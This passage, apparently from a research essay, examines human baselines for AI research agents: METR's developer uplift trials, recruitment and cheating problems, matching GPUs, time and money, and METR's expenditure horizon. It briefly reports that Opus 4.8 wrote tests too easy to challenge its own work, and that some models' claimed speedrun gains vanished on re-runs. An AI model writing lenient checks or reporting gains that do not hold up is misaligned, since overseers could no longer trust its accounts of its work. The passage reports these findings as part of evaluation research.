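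Familiarity seems to explain part of the result. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well, where an assistant could add little to their knowledge. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in version control) thought AI had saved three hours. The assistants were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent time checking the ones they rejected.

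### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller or newer projects. By then, agents such as Claude Code were widely used. The following February, METR published results from more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

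METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose someone has one task like that and nine others that each take two hours by hand and 5% less with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show a saving of only 5%.

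An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. The largest speed-up for any one developer was 25%. To estimate the effect of missing data, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the sample, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. This estimate is rough and could easily be too low, since the missing cases may lie well outside the range of the data.

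METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially, but describes this kind of trial as "now unreliable".

### Why these figures cannot convert a baseline

METR's trials do not provide a standard factor for converting unaided human times into assisted times. Their developers worked on software they knew very well, whereas baseliners usually meet a research task for the first time. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on unfamiliar code. The models in the first trial are also nearly two years old.

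The trials also measure the effect of allowing AI rather than the effect of using it. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

The effect of AI help also depends on who receives it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a short business problem, with or without an assistant running on GPT-4.1. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for more educated ones. An estimate of the effect from one group would therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same task and model.

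Evaluators need a randomised trial comparing researchers with and without AI on open-ended machine learning research, but none seems to have been published. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest study, a small experiment on rerunning the code of published papers to see whether a given result comes out again. Half of the attempts were on machine learning papers and half on social science papers.

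Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts at 20 papers. In half the attempts, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. In the other half, they could search the web but could not use generative AI or read the AI summaries in search results. The attempts without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with Codex did.

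This effect is much larger than the one METR found, and the work is closer to machine learning research, but the figure is weak evidence about human performance. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the person started it, so the assisted time is mostly the agent's. This is the problem described earlier with assistants that can complete a task alone. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so they measured speed but not correctness. The participants also knew what the experiment was for.

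In METR's November 2026 pilot, participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task closer to real research. But every participant had either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, so HA/H cannot be calculated from the pilot.

Applying each published figure to the same eight-hour task shows how little they agree.

| Source of the figure | Work | Change in time with AI | An 8-hour unaided task would take |
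|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own software | 19% more | 9.5 hours |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Developers' own software | 4% less | 7.7 hours |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Developers' own software | 18% less | 6.6 hours |
| Nadgir and colleagues, 2026 | Reproducing results from papers | 53% less | 3.8 hours |

### Who still agrees to work without AI

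The follow-up is more useful as evidence about recruitment. An organiser who wants results without AI help in 2026 will meet the same reluctance, but it will affect a baseline differently from how it affected METR's estimates.

METR's measured speed-up was too small because the people who expected most from AI refused to take part. It is less clear which way refusals would bias an unaided baseline. People who rarely use AI are more likely to volunteer, and they should be well practised at working without it, which would make H higher than for a typical researcher who had to give up AI. But if the best researchers are also the heaviest users of AI, the volunteers will be weaker than the field as a whole. In the worked example, the agent scored 50 and unaided people scored 40, so the agent's lead was 25%. The lead would be 11% if the volunteers scored 45, and 39% if they scored 36.

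Higher pay would help, though it may do more to attract people who need the money than people who are good at the work. METR cannot say how much of the reluctance came from its pay cut.

Withheld tasks are a smaller problem for most baselines, because the organiser chooses the tasks. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future trials. But people can still give up. One developer in the follow-up finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. If baseliners abandon the tedious tasks they would normally hand to an agent, and the organiser averages only the successful times, the results will come from the most patient or the fastest people.

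Running several agents at once distorts assisted task times more than unaided ones. Some developers in the follow-up worked on something else while an agent was busy, and struggled to say how long the original task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and the person spends 40 minutes of it on other work, the task takes 20 minutes of labour, but a simple timer shows 60, which makes AI look less helpful than it is. An organiser could avoid this by forbidding other work, but that would make the test less realistic.

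Volunteers may be out of practice at working without AI. Becker and colleagues raise this as a possible flaw in their own method, since a developer whose unaided skills had decayed would appear to gain more from AI. Decayed skills would also lower H, making the agent look better by comparison.

The experimental evidence is mixed and only partly relevant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task, some of them with AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. In a trial by Cruces and colleagues, participants answered questions about the business problem immediately after solving it, and those who had had access to AI did no worse than the rest. Both trials tested what people learned from a single task, so neither shows what happens to an expert who already had the skill and then spent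 a year delegating it.

Organisers could easily check whether baseliners are out of practice at working without AI by asking how much they use it and giving them an unaided practice task before the scored one. If heavy users do much worse than light users with similar qualifications, lack of practice is a plausible reason, and organisers should report the two groups' results separately.

### Forbidden AI use

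Unaided baselines also depend on people keeping to the ban on AI, which is unusually hard to guarantee because anyone with web access can open a chatbot in seconds. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI help in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. One interviewee contrasted these with drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug.

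The best figure for how often programmers break a ban on AI comes from METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues watched 54 screen recordings of work done under the ban and found forbidden AI use in three, or about 6%. At least one case looked accidental. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 15%. It is probably higher now, because the tools are better and people are more used to them. The developers also knew they were recording themselves, which may have made them more likely to comply.

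If 6% of participants used AI despite a ban, the average would hardly change. For an eight-hour task that AI cut to four hours, the mean would fall to about 7.8 hours. Cheating would have a much larger effect on baselines that keep only the best attempt. With three attempts per task and a 6% chance of cheating in each, about one task in six would include an attempt that used AI, and that attempt might well be the best of the three.

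Screen recording is the most direct check, but reviewing it is laborious. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, 29% of the time the developers worked. The slowdown measured from the video was 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks, so the developers recorded their time accurately even though they misjudged how much AI helped.

A screen recording cannot show what a participant does on a phone or a second computer. Nadgir and colleagues published detailed terminal logs, but these would not show a chatbot in a browser window. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial AI "after hours", between sessions, and that those who know each other may share what they have learned. A participant who never uses an AI tool could therefore still benefit from one.

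Some human times in METR's suite were recorded without such supervision. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that METR's baseliners worked under constant scrutiny, but that none of them completed the contributor's own task. METR's main evidence for how long that task takes was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had hired, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but objects to an arrangement that relies on it.

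The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies:

- lending participants restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network
- monitoring the control group's use of language models
- keeping the groups apart, for instance by scheduling them at different times
- offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay

Restricted laptops should suit machine learning tasks well, because the GPU is usually on a remote machine and the baseliner needs little more than a browser and a terminal. But working without their own editor and shortcuts may slow baseliners down.

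Offering an amnesty to participants who admit using AI takes very little effort and gives an estimate of how often people cheated. It is better to publish the results both with and without the attempts they admit to. People are most likely to turn to AI when they are stuck, so removing those attempts could leave a group that found the task easier than most people would.

Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and realism. Short, closely supervised trials make it easier to keep participants to their assigned conditions, while long trials in ordinary surroundings are more like real work. A ban should work well in a supervised eight-hour session on a borrowed laptop. It would be very hard to enforce on experts who work from home for a median of 67 hours, as Jaffe and Sherburn's did. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which would also make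 a ban easier to enforce. But human comparisons for current agents are most needed on long tasks.

### How AI researchers work in 2026

The case for assisted baselines depends on the claim that researchers now normally work with AI. Some of the best evidence comes from METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, which ran between February and April. Half regularly used Claude Code. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used AI agents for only seven months.

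Respondents to METR's survey said AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question, and their speed by a median of 3. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ widely. A human baseline uses fixed tasks, so a speed-up reported for someone's whole job is the wrong number for adjusting it.

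Company data has a similar problem. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (July 2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Even on this fairly optimistic reading, useful work may have risen much less than the amount of code.

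There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gains people report. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their own time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both were exaggerating.

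The sample is also a weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire on the subject.

These doubts are mostly about how much AI helps, not whether people use it. Someone who cannot judge how long a task would have taken by hand can still say reliably whether they used Claude Code last week, and the realism argument requires only this second kind of report. People's behavior is consistent with such reports. Some of the developers METR approached turned down $50 an hour, for work of their own choosing, because they would have had to do half of it without AI. The median survey respondent also said, hypothetically, that they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month.

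## Matching GPUs, working hours and money

Besides setting a rule on AI help, an organiser has to decide how much compute, time and money to give the humans and the AI systems. "The same compute and time" can mean identical hardware, the same number of attempts, or equal GPU-hours, wall-clock time, labour time or spending. Equalising one of these usually makes several others unequal.

### What each limit equalises

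Suppose every experiment uses one GPU for an hour, and neither the agent nor the person can plan the next experiment before seeing the last result. The agent needs five minutes and $5 of model use to prepare an experiment. The person needs an hour to prepare one, works eight hours a day, and earns $119 an hour for preparing experiments but nothing for waiting. The GPU costs $2.50 an hour.

| Limit on each side | Experiments the agent finishes | Experiments the person finishes |
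|---|---|---|
| 24 hours of wall-clock time | 22 | 4 |
| 10 GPU-hours, counting all rented time | 9 | 5 |
| 10 GPU-hours, counting only busy time | 10 | 10 |
| $300 | 40 | 2 |

The person and the agent have the same GPU in every row, but equal hardware alone does little to make the comparison fair. A wall-clock limit favours the agent, which prepares experiments faster and works through the night. A limit on rented GPU-hours also favours the agent, because the hours keep counting while the person thinks. TasteVal avoids this by counting only the time the GPU is busy.

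Labour time is hard to apply to both humans and agents because an agent has no working hours in the ordinary sense. It is ambiguous even for people. In eight hours of labour, the person in the example finishes four experiments if waiting counts as work and eight if it does not.

A limit on busy GPU-hours doesn't limit how much the agent thinks, which can matter a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort with the same 40 GPU-hours. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so more reasoning took the model from well behind the experts to somewhat ahead of them. They also tried a scaffold that made the model keep thinking while experiments ran. This increased its efficiency by a further estimated factor of 1.38 (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18) and cost 53% more.

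### Hours and costs in three trials

The three trials that allowed AI assistants set quite different limits.

| Trial | Limit for people | Limit for agents | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Up to 48 tracked hours within four weeks | 12 hours, or 36 in o1's extended runs | About $400 of model use for 12 hours of o1 |
| TasteVal | 40 busy GPU-hours and 120 wall-clock hours | The same | $282 for Opus 5.5, $9,123 for an expert |
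| AppSci-Bench | Four hours, as a soft limit | Three hours, plus caps on the number of turns | No figure for people |

In PaperBench, humans and AI agents each had one A10 GPU, except that the organisers provided a faster A100 for four of the human attempts because of a shortage. Starace and colleagues expect that this did not significantly affect the scores, since every submission had to run on an A10 at the end. The tracked hours included time when experiments ran unattended, so 48 tracked hours could involve well under 48 hours of work.

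The shorter time limit probably lowered o1's score only slightly. Across all 20 papers, extending its runs from 12 hours to 36 raised its average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Making it use the time it already had helped far more. In the basic scaffold, o1 often stopped early and averaged 13.2%. A second scaffold, which removed the option to stop and told the model to work in small steps, raised the average to 24.4%. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%.

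In TasteVal, the models' attempts took a median of 48 wall-clock hours, compared with 67 hours of work for the experts. The limit was 120 hours. If that had meant five consecutive days, the experts would have had to work more than 13 hours a day, so their clock presumably ran only while they were working.

The size of TasteVal's GPU budget seems to have mattered less than its price. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended earlier, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cut-off of 10 hours or more. But 67 hours of work at $119 an hour costs about $8,000, while 40 hours on the GPU costs only $100.

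An organiser could therefore run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt. If its scores on a task were normally distributed, the best of 32 attempts would be expected to score about two standard deviations above its average. The organiser would have to pick that attempt without looking at the test scores, and could use TasteVal's validation scores to do so.

*AppSci-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8's median attempt took 13.4 minutes, about 7% of the three hours allowed, and used 11 of the 40 turns available to its coordinating model. One reason is that Opus 4.8 often wrote tests that were too easy. In 10 of 21 attempts, its first version already scored at least 99% on its own tests, so it had little left to improve. A person who used the full four hours allowed worked about 18 times as long as the agent did in its median attempt, even though their time limits were similar.

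### Whether agents get enough labour

Joel Becker of METR and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that this kind of underuse is common. They consider an agent's labour adequate if it can spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. By that standard, many benchmarks stop agents too early or let them stop themselves.

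PostTrainBench gives an agent 10 hours on an H100 GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a given test. Some agents stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. Each WeirdML task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars on it. PaperBench gave people four times as long as its main agent runs. Becker and a co-author think giving people more time was perhaps reasonable for the models of early 2025, whose results stopped improving early in a run, but they expect the models of April 2026 to make much better use of a larger budget.

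Becker and a co-author draw their best evidence from RE-Bench. METR's staff expected agents' scores to level off as they paid for more attempts, but the scores kept rising. The gains came from making many attempts and keeping the best, rather than from improvement within single attempts, which usually plateau. This works on RE-Bench because agents can see their scores as they go. It would work less well on PaperBench, where agents never see the grading criteria. They also say that METR does not yet know which tasks benefit from more tokens.

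The argument is a convincing criticism of benchmarks that claim to show the most a model can do. It does not show that an agent should always get as much money as a person, because an organiser who wants to know what an agent achieves in a working day has a good reason to stop it after that long.

METR's review of capability metrics describes two ways to report an agent's ability that make spending explicit. The first is the agent's score at the highest reasonable level of spending, which is not well defined if the score never plateaus. The second is the least the agent has to spend to reach a fixed score, which has no finite value if the agent never reaches that score.

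Spending also affects trends in time horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the length of tasks agents can do triples each year, and the cost of running them also triples, they stay equally competitive with people on price. If costs grow faster than task length, part of the apparent progress in time horizons comes from higher spending, and the newest agents are becoming less competitive on price.

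### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that compares people and agents on the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon on an optimisation problem is the budget in dollars at which the agent and a human produce equal improvement. The agent produces more improvement than the human below that budget, and less above it.

The horizon is the point where two curves of improvement against spending cross, one for people and one for the agent. METR draws the human curve as a straight line, assuming that each further 1% improvement costs about the same over the range that matters. The agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, because agents find the easy improvements quickly and then find few others.

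Here is an invented example, where x is the budget in dollars and improvement is in percent:

human improvement = x ÷ 2,500

agent improvement = 0.02 × √x

| Budget | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $625 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The curves cross at $2,500, which is the expenditure horizon, but a sensible buyer would switch to the human at $625. At that point the agent's curve is as steep as the human line, and every dollar after that buys more improvement from the human. The agent has by then gained 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 from a human. METR calls this $625 difference the cost saving, and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate and explain.

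METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human line, it interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours of work. Those records made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 1% for every 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code changes. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

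METR then ran six models, starting from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100s. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300, with a gain of about 1%.

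These sums are small compared with the $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the speedrun by April 2026. The speedrun's maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too brittle to accept. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If that range held at Opus 4.8's horizon, only about $330 to $990 of the $3,300 went to the model. METR leaves GPU costs out of the human line on the grounds that the contributors spent little on them. One had paid about $3,000 for GPUs across roughly 18 records, mostly running one experiment at a time on a single GPU. So the comparison matches dollars but not hardware, since the agents had 32 GPUs and used them inefficiently.

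METR argues that a more efficient set-up would lower the agents' costs without changing the horizons much. This is plausible where an agent's curve has flattened, because the crossing point then depends mainly on how much the agent can find rather than on the cost of finding it.

The estimate of human cost matters far more, as METR's own recalculation shows.

| Assumed cost of human labour per 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
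|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold range in the human cost produces a 120-fold range in Opus 4.8's horizon. At the low end, the ranking of the two models also reverses. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it seems to depend on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing further after $10,000.

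METR thinks its $2,500 estimate of the human cost is probably too low. The estimate leaves out time spent thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others, which took one contributor about 500 hours in a year. That is about 28 hours for each of 18 records, more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews. Counting such time for everyone would roughly double the human cost and lengthen the agents' horizons.

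Other problems would make the horizons too short. Record 78 already contained some agents' work, which may have used up improvements that agents find easily. Starting from an older record would avoid this, but when METR tried record 12, some models already knew about later records. METR did not use those runs as evidence.

The measure also stops working once agents are good enough. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending on four of their tasks. Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout, and the curves never crossed within the observed budgets, so it had no well-defined horizon. In that case, METR suggests reporting the cost of each further 1% gain by an agent, as it does for people.

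### The curve for people with agents

METR's first two curves show people and agents working separately. Because most researchers now work with agents, METR also sketches a hypothetical third curve for people assisted by agents. If people choose well when to use an agent, this curve should be at least as high as the other two at every budget, since they can always do all the work themselves or leave it all to the agent.

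The invented example shows where the advantage could come from. Suppose a person spends the first $625 on the agent and the rest on their own labour, and the agent's changes do not make further improvements harder to find. A total budget of $2,500 then buys a 0.5% improvement from the agent and 0.75% from the person. The total is 1.25%, compared with 1% for either alone. With $10,000, the pair reaches 4.25%, compared with 4% for the person alone and 2% for the agent alone, and closer collaboration could achieve more.

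People do not always choose well, though. METR cites its own 2025 trial, in which developers took longer with AI, as evidence that a hybrid curve can fall below the human one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the missing hybrid curve perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because a horizon for agents alone shows very little about how much agents speed up human researchers.

Nobody has measured the curve because that would require comparing people with and without AI at several levels of spending. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but difficult to organise. It would have the recruitment problems described earlier, and tracing each curve instead of finding a single point would take many expensive hours of expert work.

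Public records are a poor substitute because they do not reliably show who used AI. METR's "human" line may therefore include AI-assisted work, and its cost estimate leaves out whatever contributors spent on AI.

METR's November 2026 pilot compared two hybrid curves with each other, but in human hours instead of dollars. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. If the Fable 5 users had run up $540 more in model costs, they would have saved time but no money.

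### Charging the assistant to the human side

An organiser who counts only the baseliner's hours in any assisted baseline leaves out the cost of the AI assistant, even though the agent under test may have a strict budget.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That would pay for about 80 of Opus 5.5's attempts at a TasteVal task, and is more than twice the most that METR spent on a five-day NanoGPT run. The figure is extreme, but a baseliner with no spending limit on their assistant could come much closer to it than an organiser might expect, for instance by running many copies of an agent at once and submitting the best result.

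Suppose a baseliner works for eight hours at $150 an hour, and the agent under test may spend $300.

| Rule | Assistant | Labour | Total for the human side | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $3,000 | $1,200 | $4,200 | $300 |
| Assistant capped at the agent's budget | $300 | $1,200 | $1,500 | $300 |
| Equal totals | $300 | $1,200 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Without a spending cap, the human's AI assistant costs $3,000, ten times the agent's $300. If the human side wins, the person's good judgement may have contributed, or the extra $2,700 of AI use may explain the whole win. Running the agent with $3,000 would help to distinguish these explanations.

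Capping spending on the human's AI assistant at the agent's budget best shows what a person adds, because both sides then have the same amount of AI. Giving both sides the same total budget is best for deciding how to spend research money, since the agent also gets what would have gone on wages. A trial without a cap can still describe how researchers with ample funding work, but only if the organiser publishes what the participants spent.

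A low spending cap also makes the baseline less realistic. A researcher who normally leaves several agents running would have to ration them, and might spend part of the session worrying about the bill. If the baseline is meant to represent ordinary practice, it makes more sense to set the cap above what most participants spend in a pilot, so that it stops only extreme use.

Of the three trials, TasteVal reports its costs most clearly. The $9,123 for an expert covers wages, GPU time, the coding agent and the other models that supported the attempt, and the $282 for Opus 5.5 covers the same items except wages. *AppSci-Bench* doesn't report how much AI its participants used. Opus 4.8 used about three times as many tokens when it worked unattended in Claude Code, the product those participants had, as it did in the benchmark's own scaffold. The participants may therefore have had considerably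 more AI help as well as more time.

An assistant's cost is fairly easy to measure if the organiser supplies a metered account, which records every token and can enforce a spending limit. A personal subscription with a flat monthly fee doesn't show how much a participant used. Organisers can convert token counts to dollars as *AppSci-Bench* does for its agents, by multiplying them by the provider's published prices, with a separate rate for input that the provider has stored from an earlier request.

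Organisers should publish token counts as well as dollar figures, because dollar figures can change for reasons unrelated to ability. In early tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of the model making the research decisions about fivefold just by making better use of stored input, and its measured performance stayed the same.
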